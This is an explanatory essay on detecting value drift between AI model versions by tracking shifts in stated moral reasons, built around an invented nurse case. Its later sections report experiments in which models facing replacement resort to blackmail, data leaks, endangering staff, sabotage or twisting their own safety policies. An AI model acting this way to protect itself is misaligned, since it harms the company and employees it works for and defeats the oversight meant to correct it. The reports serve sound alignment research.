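# Shifts in moral justification as an early signal of value change between AI model versions

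## What does it mean for a model to keep its verdicts but change its reasons?

A large language model is a program that learns to produce text from a large body of writing and is then trained further by its developer to answer questions and carry out tasks. People ask these models moral questions, such as whether to report a colleague or keep a promise that has become a burden. Developers often replace their models, and a new version may answer such questions differently from the old one. Comparing the two versions' answers is the obvious way to check for this. Another way is to compare the reasons they give, since a model's reasons might change while its answers stay the same, which would be an early sign that its values have changed.

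Suppose a nurse gave a patient a tablet an hour late, the delay did no harm, and the nurse asks a model whether to tell the patient. The old and new versions of the model both answer yes. The old version's reason is that the patient has a right to know what happened in her care. The new version's reason is that telling her will help her, because she takes the same tablets at home and will be more careful to take them on time. If she had instead finished the course that morning, the news would be of no use to her, so the new version would answer no, while the old version would still answer yes.

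The example also needs a reason against telling the patient, or no version would ever answer no. Here that reason is worry, since a patient who hears of even a harmless mistake may trust the ward less and sleep badly.

A *model version* is one fixed set of the numbers that training produces, which the developer saves or releases under a separate name. The *verdict* is the model's answer to the moral question, here yes or no. A *consideration* is a feature of the case that counts for or against an act. In this case, the right to know and the benefit count for telling, and the worry counts against it. A *stated reason* is a consideration or principle that the model names in support of its verdict, either in its answer or in its chain of thought, the step-by-step text that many models produce before they answer. An *operative reason* is a consideration that, if changed, would change the verdict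 or at least its probability.

The reasons a model states may differ from its operative reasons, which are the ones that determine its verdict. Removing the benefit changed the new version's verdict, so the benefit was operative for that version. This did not show that the right to know was operative for the old version, which can only be tested by changing the right. Suppose the patient told the ward on admission that she did not want to hear about harmless slips. If the old version now answers no, with the benefit still removed, the right was determining its verdict. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which stated reasons match operative ones, and it is often imperfect. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) reports that justifications and choices did not match in some of the 13 models it covers.

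The *weight* of a consideration is how strongly it pushes the verdict one way. *Drift* is any change in a model's values or dispositions between versions, good or bad. A *verdict flip* is a case where the new version reverses the old version's verdict. A *justification shift* is a change in the stated reasons for the same verdicts on the same cases. The nurse's original question produces a justification shift but no verdict flip.

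### What a replay test records

Software teams check for unwanted changes with regression tests, in which they rerun a fixed set of inputs after each update and compare the new outputs with the stored ones. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (Zhou, 2026) recommends regression tests for language models inside medical and similar products. Providers periodically release new model versions, which can change a product's behaviour even when its own code stays the same.

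*Alteron* (2026) describes a tool that replays old cases on each new version of a text classifier, a program that assigns labels to text. Its developers build a test set once and store it with a hash, a checksum that would expose any later edit. They run every version on this set and save the outputs, and the tool raises an alarm when the change from one version to the next crosses a preset threshold. Across three updates and nine dataset profiles, it flagged 16 regressions in 81 comparisons, 11 of them serious enough to block a release. Replaying old cases therefore does catch regressions, including some that accompany a gain in overall accuracy.

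When testers apply this method to moral questions, the output they store is a verdict. Both versions answer yes to the nurse's question, so the test counts no flips and scores them as identical. A careful tester might also include the question without the benefit, which would have revealed the difference. But a case with ten considerations, each present or absent, has 1,024 variants, and nobody will write them all out for every case. The difference was already visible in the new version's answer to the original question, which cited the benefit.

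### Verdicts, relevant properties and weighing

Two moral theories can agree about what to do and disagree about why. Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, give this old observation a precise form. They start from a theory's verdicts, which they call its deontic content: for each situation, the options that the theory permits. Behind the verdicts they put two further things. A relevance function picks out, in each situation, the properties that matter morally. A weighing relation ranks sets of those properties against each other. An option is permissible if its set of relevant properties weighs at least as much as the set belonging to every available option:

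R(K) = { x in [K] : N(x, K) ⊵ N(y, K) for every y in [K] }

Here K is the situation, [K] the options open in it, R(K) the permissible ones, N(x, K) the relevant properties of option x, and ⊵ means "weighs at least as much as".

The same verdicts can come from different pairs of relevance function and weighing relation. One of their examples is ethical egoism, the view that each person should pursue his or her own interest. It can be formulated in two ways that agree on every verdict but differ over what is relevant. In the first, what matters depends on who is choosing, so Ann's welfare matters when Ann chooses and Bob's matters when Bob does. In the second, the same thing matters whoever is choosing, namely the chooser's own welfare.

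Philosophers disagree about whether such differences matter. Dietrich and List compare the problem to one in science, where two theories can fit the same observations but explain them differently. An instrumentalist, who asks only that a theory fit what people observe, thinks the choice between them matters little. Dietrich and List report that the philosopher Jamie Dreier takes a similar view in ethics, but they disagree with him. They think anyone who cares why an act is right should want a record of a theory's reasons as well as its verdicts.

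A developer watching for drift does not have to settle this, because the matching theories agree on all cases and the two versions of the model do not. The versions agree on the nurse case in the test set but disagree once the benefit is removed. Even a thoroughgoing instrumentalist has reason to care about that, since the difference in reasons also means different verdicts on cases nobody has tested yet. If two versions agreed on every possible case, their different reasons would not signal any later difference between the verdicts of those same two versions.

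### Dropped, reweighted or reworded

The nurse in the question can either tell the patient or stay silent. Telling has three properties that might matter: it respects the patient's right to know, it benefits her, and it worries her. Staying silent has none of these, so telling is the right answer when its relevant properties favor it on balance. For the old version, they do so with or without the benefit.

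Training could have caused a *dropped principle*, where the new version no longer counts the right to know. Only the benefit and the worry then matter, and the benefit outweighs the worry, so the answer becomes no if the benefit is removed. Or training could have caused a *reweighting*, where all three properties still count but their weights have changed, so that the right to know alone no longer outweighs the worry, although the right and the benefit together still do.

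Both histories lead to the same two verdicts, yes when the benefit is present and no when it is absent. Telling them apart requires asking about another case, one in which the news would neither help nor worry the patient.

| What telling would do | Old version | New version, if it dropped the principle | New version, if it reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect her right, help her, worry her | Yes | Yes | Yes |
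| Respect her right, worry her | Yes | No | No |
| Respect her right only | Yes | No reason either way | Yes |

There is no sharp line between dropping a principle and reweighting it. Dietrich and List describe a special case in which every property has a numerical weight, which can be positive or negative, and the weight of a set of properties is the sum of its members' weights. A property with zero weight then affects no verdict, just as if it were irrelevant, so from the outside a dropped principle looks the same as one whose weight has been reduced to zero.

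The weights of moral considerations need not simply add up. On holistic theories, the force of one property depends on which others are present. Jonathan Dancy, who defends this view, holds that an act's illegality is sometimes a reason against it and sometimes a reason for it, as a protest against the law. If a model weighs considerations this way, the right to know has no single weight, and the weight a tester measures in one set of cases may not apply to another.

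*Rewording* changes neither relevance nor weighing. If the new version had written that the patient "is owed the truth about her treatment", it would probably have been giving the old version's reason in other words. But a patient can waive a right to know, and it is less clear that she can release a nurse from a duty of honesty. The two phrases could therefore stand for different considerations, which could support different verdicts in a later case. Someone has to decide how finely to divide considerations. Dietrich and List show that if any property may count as a reason, including "being this option in this situation", then one can find a set of reasons to fit any conceivable pattern of verdicts, but those reasons don't explain it. They conclude that one must first commit, at least provisionally, to a list of admissible properties, and anyone comparing two versions of a model must do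 the same.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, met this problem in practice when they matched considerations written by philosophers with those written by models. Their automatic similarity score depended on sentence structure and verb choice as well as moral content. To reduce the effect, they removed the opening verbs from each item, then had a language model read the likely pairs in context and judge whether the two items meant the same thing.

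A model can also leave out of its answer a consideration that it would list if asked. Zhu and Lazar asked models to list what a good moral analysis of a case should cover, and compared the lists with ones that philosophers had written for the same 100 cases. Claude Opus 4.6's lists captured 89.0% of the philosophers' content, while its ordinary open-ended answers scored 70.9%. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored 86.2% on lists and 53.5% on open-ended answers. It may be easy to score well on lists, since even a model with three billion parameters reached 81.2%. Still, the gap between lists and answers is wide enough that a single answer that omits the right to know is weak evidence that the new version has dropped it.

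### From the accuracy of verdicts to the quality of reasoning

Like the replay test, most published tests of moral ability in language models reveal little about the reasons behind a verdict. *Beyond Verdicts*, a survey by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar for the 2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, reviewed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025. All but one tested models on their verdicts, and 52 compared those verdicts with a reference standard, such as the judgments of crowd-workers or experts. Thirty-three asked the models for justifications, and 27 tried to assess the quality of the reasoning. None examined whether the verdicts were actually based on the justifications.

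Snoswell and colleagues want researchers to focus on the quality of reasoning rather than the accuracy of verdicts. They argue this partly because reasonable people disagree on most moral problems above a certain complexity, so there is often no correct answer for a verdict to match. Their other argument, which bears more directly on drift, is that a justification has value only to the extent that it expresses considerations the agent would treat as equally binding in similar cases, because that allows others to predict the agent and cooperate with it. On this view, when the old version appeals to the patient's right, it also indicates how it would treat other patients, including those whom the news will not help.

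In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) had already divided moral competence into five abilities, including identifying the morally relevant features of a case and weighting their importance. Those two are close to the relevance function and the weighing relation. Seth Lazar, an author of both papers, defines the broader ability in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* as recognising, understanding and acting on reasons.

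In a *Nature* paper described by UAB Reporter (2026), the philosopher Joshua May and researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities also separate moral performance from moral competence. Moral performance is producing appropriate answers, and moral competence is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. They propose adding and removing relevant and irrelevant details in each test question to see whether the model can tell them apart, which is much like taking the benefit out of the nurse's question. May does not believe that current models have moral competence, whereas Zhu and Lazar attribute much of the models' poor results to how testers ask and mark the questions.

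These researchers mostly ask how well a given model reasons. Drift is a difference between two models, and grading the quality of each model's reasoning would not necessarily reveal it. A philosopher could give full marks to both answers to the nurse, since a patient's rights and a patient's welfare are both respectable grounds for telling her. To notice the change, the philosopher would have to record which ground each version gave.

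## Why might reasons change before verdicts do?

Recording the reason each version gave provides an early warning only if reasons tend to change before verdicts. One argument for expecting this is that the verdict on the nurse's question is yes or no, while the considerations behind it vary in weight. Since the verdict depends only on which side outweighs the other, the balance can shift a long way before the verdict changes.

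### A weighted score

Some arithmetic makes the argument easier to test. The numbers below are invented and describe no real model. Suppose each version adds up its considerations, as in the additive special case that Dietrich and List describe:

score = a × right to know + 2 × benefit − 1.5 × worry

The version answers "tell her" if the score is above 0. The right to know counts as 1, or as 0 if the patient has waived it. The benefit is 2 in the original case and 0 for the patient who finished her tablets that morning. The worry is 1 in both cases. Over four versions, the weight a falls from 3 to 0 while the other weights stay the same.

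| Version | a | Score if the news helps her | Verdict | Score if she has finished the tablets | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5.5 | Tell | 1.5 | Tell |
| 2 | 2 | 4.5 | Tell | 0.5 | Tell |
| 3 | 1 | 3.5 | Tell | −0.5 | Don't tell |
| 4 | 0 | 2.5 | Tell | −1.5 | Don't tell |

The verdict in the original case never flips. It would flip only if *a* fell to −2.5, which would mean the model was treating the patient's right to know as a strong reason to keep quiet. The patient who has finished her tablets is a *near-boundary case*, one whose considerations almost balance, and the verdict in her case flips at the third version. Anyone able to measure *a* directly would have seen it fall one version earlier.

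When a falls by 1, the score falls by 1 in every case where the patient has the right, but the verdict flips only if the old score was between 0 and 1. A test set with no such cases shows no change in verdicts, however large it is.

*Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) proves something similar for models that make predictions from tables of data. It divides each prediction into contributions from the table's columns using Shapley values, a game theory method for dividing a total among those who produced it. The contributions add up to the difference between that prediction and the average one, so if a model makes different predictions for two rows, at least one contribution must differ. But contributions can also change when the distribution of predictions doesn't. The paper's example is a model that adds two numbers. In the old data, the first number runs from 0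 to 1 and the second from 1 to 2. Swapping these ranges in the new data changes both contributions but leaves the distribution of totals the same.

Their proof covers new data under an unchanged model, whereas drift involves applying a new model to old cases. The same arithmetic applies, because the nurse's score is also a sum and cannot change unless one of its terms does. But the terms can change without changing the sum. If the second version had lowered a to 2 and raised the weight of the benefit from 2 to 2.5, the original case would still score 5.5, and the verdict and the model's confidence in it would be unchanged.

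If the threshold stays at 0 in this model, a verdict cannot flip before a weight changes. The weight doesn't have to change first, however, because both could change in the same update.

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on whether models that give the same answers can differ in how close they are to changing them. The researchers trained models with seven or eight billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on survey questions where two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, give different majority answers. They varied the share of training examples that gave one group's answer from 0% to 100%. On survey questions not covered in training, the models' leaning followed that share between about 30% and 70% but barely changed outside that range.

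They then tried to change some of the trained models' answers. One set had been neutral after the first stage of training and leaned Republican after the last, while another leaned Republican after both. Under a prompt-time intervention called Override, 10% of answers flipped in the first set and 2% in the second. Under an intervention that changed the models' parameters, 36% and 20% flipped. "Leaning Republican" covers a wide band of scores, so the second set may simply have held more extreme preferences. Even so, models that a coarse measure puts in the same class can differ considerably in how easily their answers flip. These were political opinions, though, and nobody recorded the models' reasons.

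### When either reason would do

A reason can also disappear unnoticed when another reason is enough to produce the same verdict. In the first version, the right to know (3) and the benefit (4) each outweigh the worry (1.5) on their own. Philosophers call an outcome *overdetermined* when it has more than one cause that would have been enough. If either consideration vanished, the nurse would still get a yes. The loss would change the verdict only in a case that lacked the other consideration.

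The philosopher Richard Henson observed in *What Kant might have said* (1979) that a dutiful act can be overdetermined, as when someone helps a friend from both duty and affection. Ferguson explains in *Kant on Duty in the Groundwork* that, on Henson's interpretation, such an act has moral worth if duty alone would have been sufficient. The case of the patient who has finished her tablets can be used in the same way to test whether the right to know is sufficient by itself.

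*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) describes the problem this creates for researchers who look for causes inside neural networks, such as language models. It uses a standard example from philosophy in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, both rocks hit it at once, and it shatters. The bottle would still have shattered if only one of them had thrown, so researchers who test causes by removing one at a time will conclude that neither rock mattered.

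A tester who removes one consideration at a time from the nurse's question makes the same mistake. The answer is still yes without the patient's right to know, and still yes without the benefit to her, so neither seems to matter if the tester looks only at the verdict. Mueller recommends using varied inputs, and adding a possible cause where it was absent as well as removing it where it was present. For the nurse's question, the tester would start with a patient who has waived her right and has nothing to gain, then restore each consideration separately.

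Losing the right to know is detectable in the weighted score, which drops from 5.5 to 2.5. But a model might instead stop at the first sufficient reason it finds, and then losing a spare reason would change neither the verdict nor its probability. It is unclear how often language models behave like this. *Representation in large language models* (2025) calls redundancy a ubiquitous feature of neural networks. Mueller agrees that it is common, but he adds that when several causes in a network produce one effect, their contributions often add up, so each remains detectable. When he wrote, researchers had not yet found a case in a large language model where several causes acted at once and each would have been enough on its own.

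Researchers have found a related arrangement, which philosophers call *preemption*. One component produces the output and suppresses a second, which takes over if the first is removed. If moral considerations worked this way, a model version could lose its concern for the patient's rights and still answer yes, because a concern for her welfare would take over.

Overdetermination can also cause a false alarm. If two considerations are each enough for a verdict and one version's justification includes only the first, the next version's might include only the second, even though neither has lost any force. Kant's interpreters disagree about a similar question. Ferguson reports that Barbara Herman asks which motive was primary, while Noa Latham argues that it makes no sense for a person to have several motives for an act and be moved by only one. If Latham's point applies to models, a change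 from "she has a right to know" to "it will help her" may not reflect a change in what determines the verdict. Testing the variant without the benefit would show whether it does.

### Gradual change, frequent versions, readable reasons

The one-release lead in the table depends on the value of a falling in steps. If a single update had cut a from 3 to 0, the near-boundary case would have flipped in that same update. Training could also introduce a rule, such as never disclosing harmless errors, which would flip every verdict of this kind at once, including the one in the original case.

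Some training does change models abruptly. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tested copies of small models saved during training. Each copy answered 550 questions on 11 contested topics five times, and GPT-4o classified every response as supporting, neutral or opposed. The largest changes came in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate example answers. In one run, the probability that a three-billion-parameter model took a neutral stance on immigration rose by 0.38, and it was close to its peak after 9% of the training steps. Preference training, which usually follows, teaches a model to favour some answers over others. With a standard dataset, it lowered the probability of a neutral stance on immigration by only 0.10 to 0.17, depending on the method.

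Those runs began from models that had never been trained to answer questions, so the jump is probably bigger than most updates between releases would produce. Bhatia and colleagues also found that preference training could reshape values if the preferred and rejected answers expressed clearly different values. Still, the result suggests that someone who sees only the releases may see a single jump where testing every saved copy would show a gradual change.

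How often the versions are compared matters for the same reason. An outsider who tests only the first and third versions finds in a single comparison that *a* has dropped from 3 to 1 and the verdict has flipped. The developer is more likely to get a warning, because they could also have tested the second version or a copy saved during training.

The hardest condition to meet is that someone can read the reasons. The example has so far assumed that a tester can see a directly, but the tester sees only text, and a reason may appear in text only when its weight is above some threshold. Suppose a version mentions the right to know whenever it gives it any positive weight. Versions 1, 2 and 3 would then all mention it, and only version 4 would drop it, one release after the near-boundary case had flipped. Checking only whether a reason is mentioned can therefore reveal the change later than the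 verdicts do. To detect it earlier, a tester has to measure something graded, such as how often the right comes up over many answers or whether the model treats it as the main reason.

Stated reasons may also vary in a model that has not changed. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) asked five models for a yes-or-no judgment on 100 moral scenarios, and for which of six ethical theories best described their reasoning. It took three samples per scenario, with each model's reasoning mode on and off. Depending on the model and mode, the judgment varied between samples on 0 to 7 scenarios, and the theory on 4 to 22. Six options leave more room for variation than two, and a self-chosen label describes reasoning less precisely than a list of considerations does. Even so, a tester who treated every change of label as a change of values would raise many false alarms.

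### Near-boundary cases and repeated answers

Choosing better test cases is another way to detect the change early, and it takes less work than analyzing reasons. Suppose a patient has finished her tablets and is unusually anxious, so that the worry is 1.5 instead of 1. She scores 0.75 under the first version and −0.25 under the second, so her verdict flips at the second version, which is when a first changes. A test set with many cases like hers would give as much notice as measuring a directly, and the tester would not have to interpret any text.

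Alternatively, the tester can put the same question to a version many times and count the answers. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and a setting called *temperature* controls how much. If the model picks between yes and no in the standard way, and the score measures how far it favours yes, the chance of a yes is

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−score / T))

where T is the temperature. At a temperature of 1, the first patient who had finished her tablets gets a yes 82% of the time from version 1, 62% from version 2 and 38% from version 3. So the probability, too, gives warning at the second version, before the majority answer flips at the third.

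Sampling verdicts can detect the shift with few answers only when the case is near the boundary between yes and no. By the usual formula for comparing two proportions, a tester needs about 80 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall from 82% to 62%, at a 5% risk of a false alarm. In the original case, the chance of a yes falls from 99.6% to 98.9%, and detecting that takes about 2,400 answers from each version. Testers wouldn't need to count answers if they had the exact probabilities, which many services don't reveal, because at this temperature the logarithm of the odds equals the score, and the score falls by 1 in both cases.

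Lower temperatures sharpen the contrast. If the score of an exactly tied case rises by 0.1, the probability of a yes goes from 50% to 73% at a temperature of 0.1, but only to 52.5% at a temperature of 1. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) proves a general result of this kind. It examines the signal that a very small change to a model's parameters leaves in the first word, or piece of a word, that the model produces. As the temperature approaches zero, this signal vanishes for inputs with a single most likely output, but almost always grows without limit for inputs where two outputs tie for most likely.

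A working test based on this idea sends random inputs to a model three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that get more than one output. Later it samples these inputs again and checks whether the outputs have changed. On most of the commercial services tested, finding enough such inputs took fewer than 1,500 requests, and the method cost about a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest one that relied on outputs alone. However, the test reacts to any change in the model. A provider that stores the parameters at lower precision to save money could set it off without any change in values. Moral cases chosen to be near a boundary are likely to have some of the same weakness, since very small changes can flip them.

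Close cases may also be scarce in an ordinary test set. Madur's models changed their judgment on at most 7 scenarios in 100, although he ran three of the five at temperature 0, which would hide some close cases. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) sampled verdicts from four models 15 times on each of 200 everyday dilemmas from Reddit. It scored the spread of verdicts from 0 (all 15 agreed) to 1 (an even split among five options). DeepSeek V3 averaged 0.157, but GPT-4.1 averaged 0.043 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 0.055, which is close to giving the same verdict every time.

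In the same experiment, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also rewrote the dilemmas, changing small details or the point of view, or adding a persuasive remark, while keeping the central conflict. The estimated chance that a rewrite would flip the verdict was between 15% and 25%, depending on the model, for dilemmas with a spread near 0.05, and between 35% and 55% for those with a spread of 0.4. So disagreement between repeated answers helps identify verdicts that are easy to flip, at least when the change is to the wording and not the model's training. A tester could use it to pick near-boundary cases before the next version arrives.

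How much the probability reveals also depends on the model's training. Liu and colleagues found that direct preference optimization, a common method of preference training, left models highly confident in their answers whatever mixture of opinions they had learned from. Such a model may answer yes almost every time until shortly before it begins to answer no. The models' leaning followed the training mixture more closely when they reasoned before answering, so whether a model reasons first could also matter.

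Even a clear fall in probability doesn't show what caused it. The drop from 82% to 62% came from a lower weight on the right to know, but raising the weight on worry from 1.5 to 2.5 would have produced the same drop. These two changes can lead to different verdicts for other patients. Suppose a patient has waived her right, and the news would help her a little (a benefit of 1) and worry her a little (a worry of 1). Her case scores 0.5 if the right has lost weight, so the nurse should tell her, but −0.5 if worry has gained weight, so the nurse should not.

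A tester who thought of that patient could tell which of the two explanations is right from verdicts alone, and with enough such variants could estimate every weight. If stated reasons are faithful, they would point to the right explanation without variants, even on the original question, where the verdict is far from changing. Whether that takes fewer than 2,400 answers depends on how much a version's reasons vary between answers.

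## Do models that act alike for different reasons diverge later?

A change in a model's reasons is worth detecting only if it leads to different behaviour in other cases. It does in the nurse example, where the two versions disagree once the patient has finished her tablets, but that example is invented. To test the idea on real models, researchers need two models that give the same answers for different reasons. They usually create the pair by training both models to behave the same way but giving each a different reason, then test them in situations the training did not cover.

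### One set of cheeses, two values

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, added a stage called midtraining between pretraining, when a model first trains on a large body of text, and fine-tuning on example answers. During midtraining, the model trains on synthetic documents that discuss its *spec*, the developer's written account of how the model should behave and why. The researchers suspected that examples of good behaviour often fit several motives, so a model that learns only from examples may pick up the wrong one.

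In their simplest experiment, Li and colleagues took two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, that had only been pretrained. They trained one copy on documents that explained a set of cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, by the value of affordability and accessibility. They trained the other on documents that explained the same preferences by a liking for things associated with American culture. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations expressing those preferences. In tests on other subjects, the first copy consistently preferred the more affordable items in areas such as art, transport and fashion, while the second endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

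A tester who knew which explanation each model had trained on could have predicted where the two would disagree, even though comparing them only on cheese would have shown no difference.

The divergence might instead come directly from the documents rather than from the reason for the cheese preference. Documents that praise affordable things might make a model favour affordable art even if it never learns about cheese. Li and colleagues also tested models trained on the documents but not on the cheese conversations. The effect was weaker in these models, which suggests that the conversations did contribute.

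Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment on six models and checked this point more strictly. Write T(d, c) for how strongly a model shows a value such as affordability, where d is 1 if it trained on the documents and 0 if not, and c is the same for the cheese conversations. They calculated

T(1, 1) − T(0, 1) − T(1, 0) + T(0, 0)

This score is zero if the documents have the same effect with and without the cheese conversations, and positive if the conversations strengthen that effect. Testing six models on two values gave twelve results: six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. The scores for the two values often differed within a single model. The Llama model scored 0.16 for America and −0.04 for affordability, while Mistral's Nemo scored 0.01 for America and 0.20 for affordability.

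Baines and colleagues call these effects small and inconsistent. They did not have all the original data or scoring code, and they trained each model once, whereas Li's team had trained theirs four times. Still, the cheese result looks less dependable than it did at first.

Which explanation is right matters more for designing training than for detecting drift. Under either one, models that gave identical answers about cheese had different values. If the documents act directly on a model's values, its reason for liking cream cheese is only a symptom of a wider change, but can still be worth checking.

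### Charter or profit

Baines and colleagues also built their own test in an invented world, so that the models would bring few associations to it. An AI dispatcher assigns trading runs to crews. It can pick the cheapest crew or follow a charter, whose rules are loosely based on egalitarian principles and never mention cost. The researchers trained one copy of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, and another on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same 8,192 examples, in all of which the cheapest crew was also the one the charter required.

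The researchers then tested cases where the charter's crew cost more, on average about one and a half times as much as the cheapest. The first copy chose the charter's crew 90% of the time, and the second chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. This resembles the nurse example, in which two models learned the same answers but disagreed once the considerations behind those answers favored different choices. But the documents had no effect on a Gemma 3 model with four billion parameters, in any amount the team tried.

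A variation on the test used fine-tuning examples that demonstrated only five of the charter's seven clauses. Models that had trained on the charter documents and models that had trained on unrelated text followed those five equally well, but the first group followed the other two more often. GLM-4.5-Air followed those two 53% of the time after training on the charter documents and 19% after training on unrelated text. For a Gemma 3 model with 27 billion parameters, the rates were 37% and 26%.

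So models that behaved alike on five clauses did not necessarily behave alike on the other two. But the documents described all seven clauses, so the models didn't have to infer the last two from a deeper principle. The gain also shrank when Baines and colleagues removed worked examples of those two clauses from the documents and left only general descriptions. The models may therefore have been partly imitating examples rather than acting on a principle.

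### Rules with and without explanations

Li and colleagues also applied midtraining to *agentic misalignment*, in which a model working as an agent does something harmful to protect itself or its goals. This is closer to moral questions than the examples of cheese and trading crews. In their test, the model handles a company's email and learns from the messages that it may be replaced. It can try to prevent this by, for example, leaking company data or putting an employee in danger.

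The spec for this experiment explained, among other things, how fear of termination can distort a model's judgment. The researchers trained the models on documents about the spec, then on short conversations in which an assistant behaves as the spec intends. The rate of harmful acts fell from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Without the documents, training on conversations that included written reasoning lowered the rates only to 48% and 14%, respectively.

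Those figures compare more training with less, so they don't isolate the effect of reasons. Another comparison by Li and colleagues comes closer. It uses three specs with the same five rules. The first gives only the rules, the second also explains the values behind each one, and the third replaces those explanations with enough detailed subrules to match the second's length.

They then looked for a fault that they call policy misuse, where a model reinterprets its own safety policies to justify a harmful act.

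| Spec | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5-32B | Policy misuse, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Five bare rules | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with explanations | 2% | 0% |

All three versions of each model had learned the same five rules, so a list of those rules would not have shown how readily a model would twist them when its own replacement was at stake. The subrules are an important control for the spec's length, but they also helped, so extra detail accounts for part of the improvement. Policy misuse is a fault in the models' reasoning. Harmful acts also fell, but they did so under both longer specs.

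The advantage of the documents may also shrink with enough fine-tuning. Li and colleagues varied the number of conversations from 1,250 to 80,000, and the documents helped at every size. But at the largest sizes, Qwen3-32B did about as well without them if the conversations included written reasoning. Both approaches had brought harmful acts close to zero by then, leaving little room to measure a difference. Conversations with written reasoning also contain reasons, so this result suggests that a model can learn reasons in more than one way. It does not show that the reasons are unnecessary.

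### The right answer with and without its reason

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Claude's developer, Anthropic, reports a similar comparison in which the correct action stayed fixed and the explanation varied. The researchers generated tens of thousands of situations that offer an assistant an unethical way to reach its goal, such as sabotaging a competing AI system. They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not take the unethical option. The model's average rate of harmful acts, across tests for blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, fell only from 22% to 15%.

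They then generated new responses with an added instruction. The most effective version told the assistant to think carefully about the role of AI agents, oppose deception and object openly to unjust rules. They deleted the instruction before training and again kept only the transcripts in which the assistant did not take the bait. Training on these transcripts cut the rate to about 3%.

The assistant always refuses the unethical option in both sets of transcripts, but the sets differ in how much it says about why. In one response from the better set, the assistant writes that altering performance data would amount to falsifying records, and it plans to argue against the flawed measure through proper channels. In a response generated without the instruction, the assistant also declines to cheat but says less about its ethical obligations. Kutasov and colleagues use *reasoning* to mean this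 explanation to the user, since they had switched off Claude's chain of thought.

Cutting every set to exactly 8,000 transcripts and repeating some of the measurements gave similar results, so the number of examples does not explain the gap. But the added instruction could have improved the responses in ways other than supplying reasons, such as by prompting the assistant to propose better alternatives.

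Another dataset makes it less likely that the models were just copying behaviour. In these conversations it is the user who faces an ethical dilemma, and the assistant gives advice. Training on three million *tokens* (words or pieces of words) of this advice reduced harmful acts about as much as training on 85 million tokens of the artificial temptations. In the last step of producing the dataset, Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have. Without that step, the rate of harmful acts was 19%, not far below the original 22%.

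Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI characters who behave well. The stories include the characters' reasons for their decisions as well as their actions. Training on a large set of this material reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the material was not written to target the blackmail test.

Two of Anthropic's released models allow a rougher comparison. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on the artificial temptations, had a blackmail rate near zero in the test, and Claude Opus 4.5, the first release to use the newer methods, scored zero. But in situations very different from those temptations, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5, a difference that the blackmail test alone would not have revealed. Reasons can't explain all of this difference, because the two models differ in many ways and the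 newer training also covered a wider range of situations.

### Insecure code for a good purpose

Training can also teach a bad motive by accident. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on answers containing code with security flaws, and the models began to behave badly on ordinary prompts unrelated to code. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear when the models were trained on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational.

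One interpretation is that fine-tuning teaches the model a character along with the coding habit, and that the character then shows up elsewhere. An assistant that adds flaws to someone's code without telling them seems careless or hostile, while one that writes flawed code for a lesson seems helpful. If this interpretation is right, the purpose of the code determined how far the change spread.

This is weaker evidence than the trading test, because the two groups of models may not have acted alike to begin with. One group learned to write insecure code with no stated purpose, and the other learned to write it for teaching. They could already have differed in how they answered an ordinary coding request. If so, a test of their verdicts, which here means their code, would have detected the difference.

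### How long the difference lasts

Companies train the models they release much more than most of these experimental models, and the extra training may remove a motive learned early. Baines and colleagues tested this in the trading example by replacing 164 of the 8,192 fine-tuning examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. The model trained on charter documents chose the charter's crew 13% of the time instead of 90%. The profit model chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time instead of 92%.

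They also varied how much more the charter's crew cost. Without conflicting examples, the charter model kept choosing that crew as its price rose, but with them it chose that crew much less often at higher prices. In the weighted score, cost had gained weight relative to the charter.

In conversation, however, the charter models with and without the conflicting examples looked alike. They knew the charter's clauses about equally well and claimed about equally often to prefer following rules over making a profit. This is a problem for early warning, because the model's behaviour had reversed while its professed values had hardly changed. A tester who asked about its values would have missed the reversal, but a few cases where cost and charter conflict would have exposed it.

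However, the questions were about the model's values in general, while a tester looking for a justification shift would read the reasons given for particular decisions. This experiment provided few such reasons because the responses in the fine-tuning examples were only about 2% as long as the full examples. A model's general statements about its values may be a poor guide anyway. Kutasov and colleagues found that models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, and the gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

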